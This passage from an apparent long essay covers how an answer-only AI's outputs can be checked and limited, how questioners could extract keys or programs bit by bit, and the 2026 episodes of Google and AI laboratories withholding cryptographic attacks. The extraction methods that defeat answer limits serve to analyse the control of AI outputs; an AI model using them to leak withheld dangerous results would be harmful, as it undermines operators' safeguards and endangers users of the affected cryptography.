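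The AI can support a "yes" by giving the checker a certificate. When someone asks whether 3233 has a factor between 2 and 53, the AI supplies 53, and the checker does one division, outputs "yes" and discards the number. A "no" has no such certificate, and the checker can't conclude "no" just because the AI supplies no factor, since the AI may have missed one or withheld it.

For factoring, the AI can also prove a "no". To show that 3233 has no factor between 2 and 50, it gives the checker 53 and 61, together with proofs that both are prime. Since a number has only one prime factorization, nothing between 2 and 50 can divide 3233. The checker therefore receives the full factorization every time it confirms a "no", even though only one bit leaves the box.

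Most problems have no known short proof that a certificate does *not* exist, so someone might have to rule out every possibility. An interactive proof can sometimes replace the missing short proof. The checker asks the AI a series of questions, some chosen at random, so that an AI defending a false claim will almost certainly contradict itself. In principle, this works for any claim that a computer could settle with a modest amount of memory, even if the computer would need an astronomical amount of time. The AI may still have to do a great deal of computation.

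A questioner who will accept any certificate can avoid proofs of "no" by asking whether each bit can be 0 and then whether it can be 1, and accepting the first "yes" the AI proves. This lets the AI choose which certificate the questioner gets, even though everything it proves is true. For example, the prime factors of 105 are 3, 5 and 7, or 011, 101 and 111 in binary. Asked whether one of them begins with 0, the AI can stay silent, and then prove that one begins with 1. Asked whether one begins with 10, it can either prove that and go on to give 5, or stay silent again and give 7. Requiring a proof of every "no" removes this choice, which could matter a great deal if the certificate is a design for something people will build.

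An RSA key has only one smaller prime, so there is nothing to choose. The AI can prevent the questioner from finding that prime, but it cannot pass off a false factor. Suppose it wrongly stays silent when asked about factors of 3233 up to 53, and the questioner takes the silence as a "no". The search then ends with a number that does not divide 3233, which shows that at least one answer was wrong.

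Committing to a fixed list of questions, one of the defences against strategic silence, makes extraction harder but doesn't prevent it. When there is only one certificate, a fixed list with one question per bit is enough. When there may be many, answers about separate bits may refer to different certificates, so the questioner can't simply combine them. *Witness Finding in the Black-Box Setting* shows that the number of questions must then grow in proportion to n², where n is the certificate's length in bits. A 1,000-bit certificate would take roughly a million questions instead of a thousand.

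### The limit on what k bits can reveal

Keeping the number of answers small gives some protection. If someone receives k bits of information, their chance of guessing a secret rises by a factor of at most 2^k.

Suppose Alice has k yes-or-no answers from the AI and uses them to guess a key, while Bob has none. Bob can toss a coin k times, treat the results as the AI's answers, and then do what Alice would do. He has a 1 in 2^k chance of getting all the answers right, and in that case he guesses as well as she does. His chance of success is therefore at least 1/2^k of hers, so hers is at most 2^k times his.

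A random 128-bit key shows what this means in practice:

| Answers | Best chance of guessing the key at once | Time to try every remaining key at a trillion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2¹²⁸ | about 10¹⁹ years |
| 1 | 1 in 2¹²⁷ | about 5 × 10¹⁸ years |
| 20 | 1 in 2¹⁰⁸ | about 10¹³ years |
| 64 | 1 in 2⁶⁴ | about seven months |
| 128 | Certain | None |

Even 20 answers make no practical difference to such a key. *Fuzzy Extractors* (Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2008) expresses the same bound as a loss of at most k bits of unpredictability, on average over the possible answers. Someone who asks "Is this exact string the key?" and hears "yes" learns the whole key from one bit, but the chance of that is only 1 in 2¹²⁸.

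Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, prove that the bound also covers guesses about any feature of the secret, such as its first half. The bound still holds if the reader is allowed several guesses or decides what to guess only after seeing the answers. The designers of a box therefore don't have to predict which part of a secret an attacker will want.

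Any estimate of how much the answers give away has to count everything that leaves the box. If each reply can be "yes", "no" or silence, 20 replies have 3²⁰ possible outcomes, or nearly 2³², so they can carry almost 32 bits. Timing adds more. Issa and colleagues cite an attack that used the delays between keystrokes in a remote login to cut the search for a password by a factor of at least 250, equivalent to about eight bits.

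With a slight change, Bob's argument also applies to public keys. Suppose every attack on a 2048-bit RSA key takes at least 2¹¹² operations. If 20 answers could reduce that to 2⁸⁰, someone without the answers could try all 2²⁰ possible sets of answers and break the key in a total of 2¹⁰⁰ operations, which contradicts the assumption. So 20 answers can't reduce the work below 2⁹² operations, and an attacker would need at least 52 answers to reduce it to 2⁶⁰.

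But 2¹¹² is only the number of steps the best *known* attack needs. If a much faster method exists, that starting figure is too high, and the key may be weak before the AI has answered anything.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound limits the factor by which the chance of guessing a secret can grow, so it guarantees little when that chance was already large. Twenty answers barely weaken a 128-bit key but can fully reveal a six-digit PIN, which has only a million possible values. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, imagine 1,000 users with random 10-bit passwords and a leak that reveals one user's password. The chance of guessing all the passwords rises by a factor of 2¹⁰, from 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in 2⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible. For an attacker who needs only one account, no matter whose, the chance of guessing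 a password correctly rises by the same factor, from 1 in 1,024 to certainty.

The cost of a wrong guess also matters. Alvim and colleagues argue that an attacker deciding whether to act needs to know how much a leak changes the expected gain, not just the ratio between the chances of success before and after it. Suppose a safe has four possible codes and holds $100, and a wrong guess costs the thief $50. With no information, the thief expects to lose $12.50 and leaves the safe alone. One bit narrows the codes to two, and the thief expects to gain $25. That bit only doubles the chance of a correct guess, from a quarter to a half, but it raises the chance of a theft from zero to a half because the thief now thinks it worth trying.

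A verdict that a fast factoring program exists can have this kind of effect on a much larger scale. The bound correctly shows that this single bit barely helps a reader guess a particular key today, but it doesn't measure how the news changes the reader's plans.

### One key or every key

Someone who extracts the factors of one public key endangers its owner and, if the key signs software updates, everyone who installs them. But the owner can replace the key, and the attacker would then need another 512 answers to factor the new one with Coppersmith's method. A factoring program would break the new key as easily as the old one, and would break everyone else's keys too.

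Solved instances usually reveal little about the method behind them. Anyone can make a list of large numbers with their factors by choosing primes and multiplying them, so a similar list from an AI contains no clue to how the AI factored the numbers. An AI that succeeds only with certain keys is an exception. If it factored only those whose two primes are close together, an expert would recognise a weakness that Pierre de Fermat knew how to exploit in the seventeenth century, using the averaging trick that split 3233 above.

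Operators could therefore protect a general method fairly well by answering questions about particular numbers and refusing questions about programs. Without such a rule, a questioner could extract the program. Suppose a practical factoring program is 5,000 characters long, or 40,000 bits. The AI shows the checker the program and its proof, and the questioner asks only about the program's bits, one at a time. If the AI proves every "yes" that it can, this takes about 40,000 answers, or 11 hours at one a second. Breaking 78 keys one at a time with Coppersmith's method would take about as many, so an attacker with more than 78 targets would need fewer answers to extract the program.

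A strict limit on the total number of answers, across all users, would prevent both kinds of extraction. With a limit of 20, nobody could obtain a 1,024-bit prime or a 40,000-bit program unless they could have come close to finding it anyway. But a single answer can reveal that a practical program exists, which could persuade other people to look for it themselves.

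## Does knowing that a result exists help others to find it?

Google ran something close to a test of this question in March 2026. Its quantum computing team announced much more efficient circuits for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography and published a proof that it had them, but kept the circuits secret. About two months later, an outside researcher published circuits of similar efficiency.

### Google's secret circuits

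How soon anyone can break elliptic curves with Shor's algorithm depends on how large a quantum computer the attack needs. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) lowered the estimate for secp256k1, the 256-bit curve behind Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures. The estimate counts logical qubits and Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is a quantum bit protected against errors, and building one takes hundreds of physical qubits. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, and it takes so long on a quantum computer that the number of Toffoli gates largely determines the running time.

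One version of the attack needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The earlier design with the fewest gates used about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits. Babbush and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits would be enough, and that a fast machine could find a private key 9 to 12 minutes after receiving the public key if it had done half the computation in advance. The Bitcoin network takes about ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might have time to redirect one.

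Craig Gidney (2026) writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that he found the improvement about a year earlier and meant to publish it in full, as he had with similar ones, but met objections. He thought it unlikely, but possible, that a quantum computer able to run the attack would exist within years, and some companies might not replace their cryptography in time. The team compromised by publishing the computing resources the attack would need, so that defenders would not wait too long, and withholding the circuits. Babbush and Neven (2026) report in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google also consulted the US government, and they urge other teams to follow the same practice.

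### How to prove something without showing it

Nobody had to take the team's word for the costs, because it published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A classic example uses square roots. Suppose Alice knows that the square of 100 leaves the remainder 301 when divided by 3233. She wants to convince Bob that she knows such a root without telling him what it is. (For a number as long as a real RSA key, finding a root like this is as hard as factoring the number.)

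1. Alice picks a random number, say 70, and sends Bob the remainder of its square, 1667.
2. Bob tosses a coin.
3. If it lands heads, Alice reveals 70, and Bob checks that its square leaves 1667.
4. If it lands tails, she reveals the remainder of 70 × 100, which is 534. Bob checks that 534² and 1667 × 301 leave the same remainder, 652.

A cheat who doesn't know the root can prepare for heads or tails but not both, because anyone who had both 70 and 534 could divide one by the other and recover 100. She has at least a half chance of being caught in each round, so her chance of surviving 20 rounds is less than one in a million. Bob learns nothing about the root, since each reply on its own is a random number. He could have made up an equally convincing record of the conversation by deciding the coin tosses first.

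Alice can also produce the proof without Bob. She writes down her first message for every round, computes a hash of them all, and uses the bits of the hash as the coin tosses. Anyone can check the result later. She could keep trying new messages until she got a lucky hash, so this kind of proof needs many more than 20 rounds.

### What the proof established

Google's secret was a circuit for adding two points on the curve, which is the most expensive part of the attack. The team wrote a program that did the following:

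1. Read the secret circuit and output its hash, so that the team could not swap in another circuit later.
2. Derive 9,024 pseudo-random test inputs from the circuit's own bytes.
3. Simulate the circuit on each input, and count its qubits and gates.
4. Stop with an error if any answer was wrong or the circuit exceeded the stated size.

An ordinary computer can do this because point addition is ordinary arithmetic and the circuit used only operations that are easy to simulate. The team ran the program inside software that produces a zero-knowledge proof of the run, a short file that anyone could use to confirm that some circuit with the published hash had passed.

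Deriving the inputs from the circuit kept the team from choosing easy ones. The team could still have changed an irrelevant detail of a faulty circuit to get new inputs, and tried again. But a circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would have only about a 2⁻¹³⁰ chance of passing all 9,024 tests, so retrying would almost certainly have failed. A small share of errors doesn't matter to an attacker, since Shor's algorithm still works most of the time.

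The proof covers a single addition, which takes at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates in the version that saves qubits. The whole attack needs 28 additions. Looking up the point to be added takes another 196,608 gates each time, and 16 more qubits overall. The total is about 81 million gates and 1,191 qubits, within the announced limits. The proof doesn't cover this last calculation, which relies on well-known methods.

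*Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, an outside assessment by the cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software, lists other gaps. Babbush and colleagues did not state explicitly how errors in 28 successive additions would combine, and the figure of 500,000 physical qubits assumes hardware that nobody has built. Outsiders also couldn't check the design for mistakes or improve it. Symbolic Software nevertheless advised all its clients to use post-quantum cryptography in new systems, because upgrading too early costs much less than upgrading too late. The announcement could therefore influence defenders while the circuits were still secret.

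### A forged proof

Two weeks after the announcement, the security firm Trail of Bits published a proof with better figures than Google's. The firm reported 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, and the proof passed Google's verification. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the firm had exploited two bugs in Google's test program and had not made a breakthrough in quantum computing.

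Each operation in a circuit has a code number for its type. The program used this number once to update the gate count and again to carry out the operation. With a carefully chosen invalid number, it skipped the count but still carried out the operation, so a circuit with about six million Toffoli gates appeared to have none. The second bug let the same qubit serve as a gate's inputs and its output, which reset the qubit to 0. A real quantum circuit can't erase a bit this way because every step has to be reversible. Erasing bits made the addition much easier to program.

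Google repaired the program by mid-April, and its estimates were unaffected. But the forgery shows that when people accept a proof about something they can't see, they lose the chance to inspect it for errors. An expert with the forged circuit would quickly have found the invalid code numbers, but one with only the program's output couldn't have told the forged proof from that of a real discovery. The verdicts of an answer-only AI have the same weakness if the checker discards the proofs, because nobody can recheck the proofs with a better program.

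Trail of Bits also used Google's figures to reason about the hidden circuit. Point addition requires a division, and one common method of division needed about 512 extra qubits to stay reversible. Google's total was too low to include them, so a circuit using that method would have to avoid them. The published figures thus gave outsiders a good idea of where to look.

### The missing technique

André Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, found a way to save that space. He submitted his paper on 1 June, 63 days after Google's. His circuits use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and somewhat fewer gates, and he published the code as well as the design.

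Small numbers show the main idea. The RSA example at the start used Euclid's method on 3120 and 17 to find the private exponent. The divisions gave the quotients 183, 1 and 1, and working back up the lines gave −367. In fact, the quotients alone are enough to get that result. Start with 0 and 1, and repeatedly subtract the next quotient times the latest number from the number before it:

- 0 − 183 × 1 = −183
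- 1 − 1 × (−183) = 184
- −183 − 1 × 184 = −367

The work can therefore be done in two stages. The circuit first runs Euclid's method and keeps a record of the steps, then replays the record to build the answer. It never has to hold the working numbers for both stages at once, which saves qubits. Starting the replay with 0 and 5 instead of 0 and 1 gives −1835, which is 5 × −367, so the circuit can divide 5 by 17 without a separate multiplication. (The actual circuits record simpler steps, such as halving and subtracting, but the principle is the same.)

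Schrottenloher took this idea from *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (Khattar, Shutty and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the same Google team. It describes a quantum algorithm that looks for a polynomial meeting as many conditions as possible, a task unrelated to breaking keys. The algorithm has to correct errors in a code, and the slowest part of that is Euclid's method, applied to polynomials. The team had made this step more efficient, and the abstract described the improvements as "broadly applicable, including to Shor's algorithm for the discrete logarithm", the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography.

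Gidney, who worked on both papers, admits that the team knew anyone could work out what the proof hid by reading the team's earlier work and putting "two and two together". He compares secrets to lies, because keeping one secret requires keeping others. Circuits for different purposes share adders, multipliers and table lookups, so a better multiplier in one paper improves the circuits in another. To keep the attack secret, Google would have had to withhold a harmless paper about polynomials five months before it announced the attack.

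Anyone who reviews a mathematical AI's answers one at a time would face the same difficulty. Suppose the AI has released 1,000 harmless theorems. To check whether any two of them combine into an attack, a reviewer would have to consider 499,500 pairs, as well as every combination with published results. A dangerous result built from unpublished ingredients might stay secret for longer, but its owners could be sure of this only if they knew the whole literature better than everyone else did.

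### Gidney's case against announcing secrets

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher on the day his paper appeared and gave three reasons why he would have expected the secret to fail even without the earlier paper:

- **Attention.** An announcement that someone has a solution and won't share it attracts people to the problem. Quantum computing is a small field, so wide publicity could increase the number of people working on a question a hundredfold.
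- **Existence.** Sometimes the knowledge that a solution exists is enough to let someone find it, because they no longer have to consider that there may be none.
- **Pressure on the holder.** A zero-knowledge proof hides the solution but identifies who has it. Someone who wants it badly enough can threaten or attack that person.

He concluded that the benefits were negligible and the costs many, and that "we should just publish openly."

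There is good evidence for the first reason. Gidney says that a public contest to improve such circuits resulted directly from Google's paper. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes this contest, in which more than 100 people took part with the help of AI agents. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both the paper that withheld the circuits and the paper on the contest that surpassed them.

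The third reason would also apply to an AI laboratory that released a verdict. If the checker had discarded the proof, nobody could be forced to hand it over, but whoever controlled the AI could be forced to ask it again. The laboratory would also have to protect its computers from thieves, who would now know that the computers held something worth stealing.

All three reasons count against announcing that one has a secret result, but none of them shows that publishing is better than saying nothing. Gidney's case for openness also depends on his view that defenders must know what resources attacks require. If he is right, saying nothing does serious harm, and once those requirements are public, withholding the method may gain little time.

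### What the news of a solution adds

Gidney's second reason is the hardest to test. His example is George Dantzig, who arrived late to a statistics class at Berkeley in 1939 and copied two famous unsolved problems from the blackboard. He mistook them for homework and solved them, though he found them a little harder than usual.

The story supports Gidney's point less well than it seems to. Nobody had solved the problems, so Dantzig couldn't have known that solutions existed. His false belief that his teacher expected students to find them gave him a reason to keep going. He was also exceptionally able, and went on to invent the simplex method, a widely used algorithm. People retell the story because he succeeded, and we don't hear about students who mistook an open problem for homework and failed to solve it.

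Other cases suggest that a solution can be hard to find even for people who know that it exists. In 1970 James Ellis, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that public-key encryption was possible in principle. His colleagues looked for a practical scheme for more than three years without success. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a new recruit, heard about the problem and within a day came up with what is now called RSA. Knowing that a solution existed may have helped him.

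The hash function SHA-0 is closer to Google's case. In 1995 the US National Security Agency replaced it with SHA-1 because of a flaw that the agency didn't explain. The two functions differ only by an extra rotation of bits, so anyone who compared them could see where the flaw had to be. Even with this clue, which was much better than a bare "yes", cryptographers didn't publish an attack until 1998, and nobody produced two messages with the same SHA-0 digest until 2004.

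The limit on what one bit can reveal helps to explain these delays. A team that was going to search anyway could have assumed that a solution existed, so hearing that it does gives the team no new technique. The news matters more to people who were undecided about searching. Suppose a group thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that an efficient attack on some scheme exists. A search would cost $1 million and would have a 50% chance of finding the attack if it exists, and the attack would be worth $10 million to the group. The search is worth $500,000 on average, which is less than it costs, so the group doesn't start. If a reliable source then announces that the attack exists, the average value of the same search rises to $5 million.

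The news also affects when people give up. If this group searched and failed without hearing the news, its estimate of the chance that an attack existed would fall from 10% to about 5%, and it would probably move on. A group that knew there was an attack would conclude that it had missed something. This is the effect behind Bostrom's idea hazard, and it depends on people believing the announcement. Fermat's note that he had a proof of his theorem kept people searching for centuries, though he was probably mistaken. A verdict from a trusted proof checker would be far more convincing than his note.

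### What one case can show

Google's case shows that others can reproduce a secret result of this kind within about two months, but not that the announcement caused them to. Besides knowing that a better circuit existed, Schrottenloher knew the resources it needed to within a few percent, knew from Google's paper that it followed the standard form of Shor's algorithm, and knew whose earlier papers to read. He was also unusually well prepared. According to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026), he had co-written the paper with the lowest qubit count for the same attack up to then, though its circuit used far more gates.

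He might have found the new circuits even if Google had said nothing. The key technique had been public since October 2025, and other people were working on the same step. Trail of Bits mentions Han Luo and colleagues' method for saving qubits in the division. The method appeared only days after Google's announcement, probably too soon to be a response. By July, *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) had reduced the attack to 835 qubits, though it needs about two billion gates.

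Secrecy has failed to prevent duplicate discoveries before. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener recalls an equation that came up in three military projects during the Second World War. The projects couldn't share their results, so each had to find the solution independently, which took six months to a year or more. No announcement prompted them. They all needed the same tool. The attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES in July 2026 also came in near-simultaneous pairs. When a problem is ready to be solved, keeping a solution secret may not delay others much longer than publishing a zero-knowledge proof of it would.

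Measuring the effect of an announcement would require many cases, including secrets that nobody announced. The record necessarily omits secrets that have held, so it is risky to infer from Google's experience that such secrets always fail quickly.

The value of the *details* is easier to see. The contest in *ECDSA.Fail* began on 30 May 2026, two days before Schrottenloher submitted his paper. Participants tried to minimise the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates for one point addition. At first they improved the old design, reducing the number of qubits from 2,715 to about 2,002. After they adopted Schrottenloher's approach, the count fell to 1,168, and many small improvements followed.

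| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Design published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | No |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | No |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Yes |
| Long and colleagues, best score by 26 July | 1,151 | 1.3 million | Yes |
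| Long and colleagues, adapted for a real attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million | Yes |

The contest's task was slightly easier than Google's because an ordinary computer supplied one of the two points. Long and colleagues adapted the winning circuit to remove this advantage, and it still used fewer qubits and gates than either of Google's circuits. Less than two months after a complete design became public, the contestants had done much better than the circuits Google was withholding.

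### AI provers and problems known to be solvable

The contest also gives early evidence of how AI agents use the knowledge that a result exists. The agents had Google's figures as a target, and the paper with the key technique was public. Long and colleagues found no sign that any agent connected the two before Schrottenloher's paper appeared. This is only weak evidence that the agents couldn't have done so, since they had only a few days, few people had joined yet, and nobody had built good tools for searching the literature. Later in the summer, a participant working with agents combined two older ideas into a new method of division that cut the score by another 16%. AI agents that read widely could make useful ideas in unrelated papers much easier to find.

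A user can get an AI to behave as Dantzig did by telling it that any open problem has a known solution, whether or not that is true. This might help, because an AI can dismiss a good idea too early, as one copy of Claude did during the search for the HAWK attack. If the claim is false, the AI may waste computing time or produce a faulty proof, but a proof checker would reject the proof. Anyone can therefore easily get whatever benefit confidence brings, without a real announcement.

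A true announcement is still useful for deciding where to spend money. The HAWK attack cost about $100,000 to find. At that price, trying 1,000 different schemes would cost $100 million, which few organisations could afford. An attacker with a reliable verdict that one scheme was weak could spend $100,000 on that scheme alone, or $1 million on ten attempts. A human search would also require persuading the few experts in the field to drop other work, whereas an AI search only requires someone to pay for more computing.

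A verdict means little unless it states exactly what the AI has proved. For an answer-only AI, that statement is a theorem in a formal language, which a rival could copy into another prover without understanding it. Google gave searchers a similar advantage. To make its proof credible without revealing the secret, it released the program that tests circuits and counts their gates, and the contest scored entries with the same kind of test. AI agents work best when a computer can score each attempt, and Google's program showed their users how to build the scorer.

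Operators could make the announcement vaguer, for example by saying only that some widely used scheme is weaker than people think. Rivals would then have less to guide their search, but the scheme's users wouldn't know to replace it, and outsiders would try to guess which scheme it was, as they did with the weaknesses that AI laboratories withheld in late 2026.

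## What happened when AI laboratories withheld cryptographic weaknesses in late 2026?

In November 2026, AI laboratories had two sets of unpublished cryptographic results. The first was Anthropic's quantum attack on structured lattices, which the company showed privately to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing it on 30 November. The second was a set of weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had each found in cryptography that protects the internet today. Both companies reported their findings to the government and kept the methods secret.

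The lattice attack is far too slow to threaten anyone at present, but the secret weaknesses worried the National Security Agency (NSA) enough that it called for faster replacement of the cryptography in sensitive systems. For ten days outsiders didn't know how many findings there were, and many thought the lattice attack had caused the alarm.

### Rumours and a review group

On 25 November Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote a blog post about the surge of AI results in mathematics. Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SH*T* (2026) quotes him as "virtually certain" that the laboratories were withholding cryptographic "bombshells". Several sources he trusted had told him this, but he hadn't seen the results and didn't guess which systems they might affect. thezvi adds that Aaronson predicted some of the new algorithms would break cryptosystems already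 in use, and thinks much of the early panic came from people misreading him.

More specific stories soon followed. CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is ‘Virtually Certain’ OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography ‘Bombshells’* reports that Aaronson had heard that one of the laboratories had a polynomial-time factoring method, though he was much less sure of that. Charles Guillemet, technology chief at Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, had heard of three breakthroughs, in factoring, elliptic curves and Ring-LWE, a structured lattice problem related to the one behind ML-KEM.

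The lattice rumour was roughly right, and the elliptic-curve rumour fits what many cryptographers now suspect. Nothing that has come out since supports the factoring rumour. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase tried to calm its customers on 28 November by saying that it had seen no specific sign of a practical threat and that no public information confirmed the factoring rumour. *Nature* and *The Guardian* had already covered the speculation. Readers who saw the same story in several places couldn't tell whether it had several sources or had spread from one.

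That weekend Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, pointed people on X to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group. CIRG listed its members, offered advice on disclosing a break and warning those affected, and promised a statement without naming its subject. Weis then posted that the group was independent of Anthropic and that he hadn't meant to hint at anything. Knodel observes that people saw the existence of a group meant to give calm, coordinated advice as evidence of a catastrophe.

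They had some reason to. People rarely set up a review group and promise a statement unless they have something to review, and several members were well-known lattice specialists, which hinted at the subject. If cryptographers had founded the group a year earlier, its existence would have revealed nothing.

### The hashed title

On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano, announced that he had been briefed on Anthropic's paper and posted a hash of its title. People often do this so they can prove later that they knew something early. Once the title is public, anyone can hash it and check that the result matches. Until then the hash is supposed to hide the title, because nobody knows a practical way to recover the input of a good hash function from its output.

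Anyone can check a guess at the title by hashing it and comparing the result with the posted digest, without reversing the function. According to thezvi's chronology, someone had recovered the 16-word title by 7:10 the next morning. It began "Quasi-polynomial quantum algorithms for integral lattices and module lattices" and then specified which module lattices.

The title would be much easier to guess than sixteen random words, because mathematicians build titles from stock phrases and the rumours had already suggested the subject. Sixteen words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 10,000 could form 10⁶⁴ titles, far too many to try. Suppose a guesser could narrow each word to eight possibilities. That would leave 8¹⁶ titles, which a machine testing a trillion a second would get through in under five minutes. The guesser would also have to try variations in spelling, since a different capital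 letter or hyphen changes the whole digest. With a hundred variations of every title, the search would take about eight hours.

Hoskinson could have prevented this with a salt, which is a random string added to the text before hashing. With a 128-bit salt, someone who guessed the right title still couldn't confirm it without trying up to 2¹²⁸ salts. He could have published the salt with the title later and proved the same thing. Google's hash of its secret circuit carried much less risk, because nobody could guess the exact arrangement of millions of gates.

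People could tell from the recovered title what kind of result Anthropic had, but not how large it was. The words "quantum" and "module lattices" suggested a connection to the post-quantum standards. The title did not show that the attack would require more computing resources than existing attacks at the key sizes in use. Before the full papers were out, the investor Nic Carter inferred a "material speedup" and predicted that designers would abandon lattices for hash-based signatures, which are much larger and more cumbersome.

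Anthropic published the papers that evening, and CIRG released its statement. The attack gave no speedup at real key sizes, and CIRG advised everyone to keep moving to the post-quantum standards, at the highest security level each application could support. It also asked AI laboratories to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent. This information helps defenders because a well-resourced attack that fails is some evidence that a scheme is strong. Anthropic had supplied a little of it, reporting that it had found no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system.

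The mathematician Elliot Glazer thought the result had never needed secrecy, and he blamed weeks of "unnecessary panic" on Anthropic and everyone who had kept quiet. His judgment is reasonable for the lattice papers, because an attack that nobody could afford to run put no users at risk, either while specialists checked it or afterwards. Some critics went further and wrongly concluded that there had been nothing to worry about. As thezvi points out, the laboratories had something else besides the lattice results.

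### OpenAI's instruction to its researchers

Also on 30 November, *The Information* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical or algorithmic problems that might break cryptography. According to the report, quoted in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026), Chen said the company had to "tread carefully" because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". His warning covered models available only to OpenAI's employees, and he named factoring, discrete logarithms, lattice problems and Boolean satisfiability among the sensitive fields.

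Together, these fields cover most of the public-key cryptography in use. Boolean satisfiability, the general form of the switch puzzles described earlier, can express the search for almost any key. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October concerned satisfiability, so the new rule might have stopped the company from attempting one of its best-known mathematical results.

A rule based on topics can also miss dangerous results. Kani's 1997 theorem threatened no cryptographic system until SIKE was designed, and the trick in Google's secret circuits first appeared in a paper about fitting polynomials. A researcher who avoided all four of Chen's fields could still have found either one.

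HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* summarises a *Financial Times* report that the NSA had also sought restrictions, before the rumours began. It wanted the two companies to leave such research to tightly defined teams that coordinated closely with the agency. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the NSA asked them to suspend the research. These may be the same request, since either would have required most researchers at both companies to stop this work. Chen's instruction is consistent with such a request, although he may have acted on his own judgment.

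### The warnings of 2 December

In an advisory published on 2 December, the NSA told owners, operators and suppliers of National Security Systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. These systems carry sensitive US military, intelligence and government work. The NSA said AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". It considered these discoveries, together with the existing concern about quantum computers, a "significant threat".

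iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* goes through the advisory's six steps. Operators should list where they use cryptography and upgrade their servers to TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web connections, because the post-quantum options require it. They should replace the keys that vouch for other keys, then re-sign certificates and software. They should also install their vendors' updates, and isolate any system that they can't upgrade.

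Some of the urgency predated the discoveries. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* notes that new purchases for these systems had to use post-quantum algorithms from 1 January 2027 anyway, and that an executive order earlier in the year had moved the federal deadline for completing the change from 2035 to 2030. An advisory a month before the January requirement would have made sense even without a new attack.

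The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a calmer joint statement the same day. They confirmed that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but judged that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to it. Both texts would be consistent with an attack that only a few rich organisations could run, or with one that nobody could run yet.

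Late that evening eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Apple and Microsoft, jointly urged organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption as soon as possible. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the reactions. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, another signatory, wrote that his company had been briefed and that the matter was "a big deal", but that he couldn't give all the details yet. He told people to assume it concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

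Prince's post shows that at least one large infrastructure company knew more than the public did. Coordinated disclosure means telling those who must repair a weakness before telling everyone else. It works well for a bug in one company's software, because that company can write a patch before others hear of it. It is harder for a weakness in a widely used scheme, because thousands of organisations have to change their systems and nobody can brief them all in secret.

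Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and saw no immediate danger.

### Working out the target from the advice

None of the official texts named the weak algorithms, but an adviser who tells people what to replace can hardly avoid giving clues. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, drew his conclusion within hours. Filippo Valsorda is a cryptography engineer, and he reasoned roughly as follows:

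1. The NSA tells operators to look for every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521. This takes in P-256 and Curve25519, the two most common 256-bit curves, while RSA is not on the list.
2. The NSA also lists pairing-based cryptography, a specialised family of schemes that mostly rely on groups of about 2²⁵⁵ points.
3. Where post-quantum signatures aren't available yet, it accepts P-384 or RSA with 3072-bit keys.
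4. The discoveries came from AI companies, and the NSA mentions no leap in quantum hardware, so the attack probably runs on ordinary computers.

He concluded that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", while ML-KEM and ML-DSA are doing fine.

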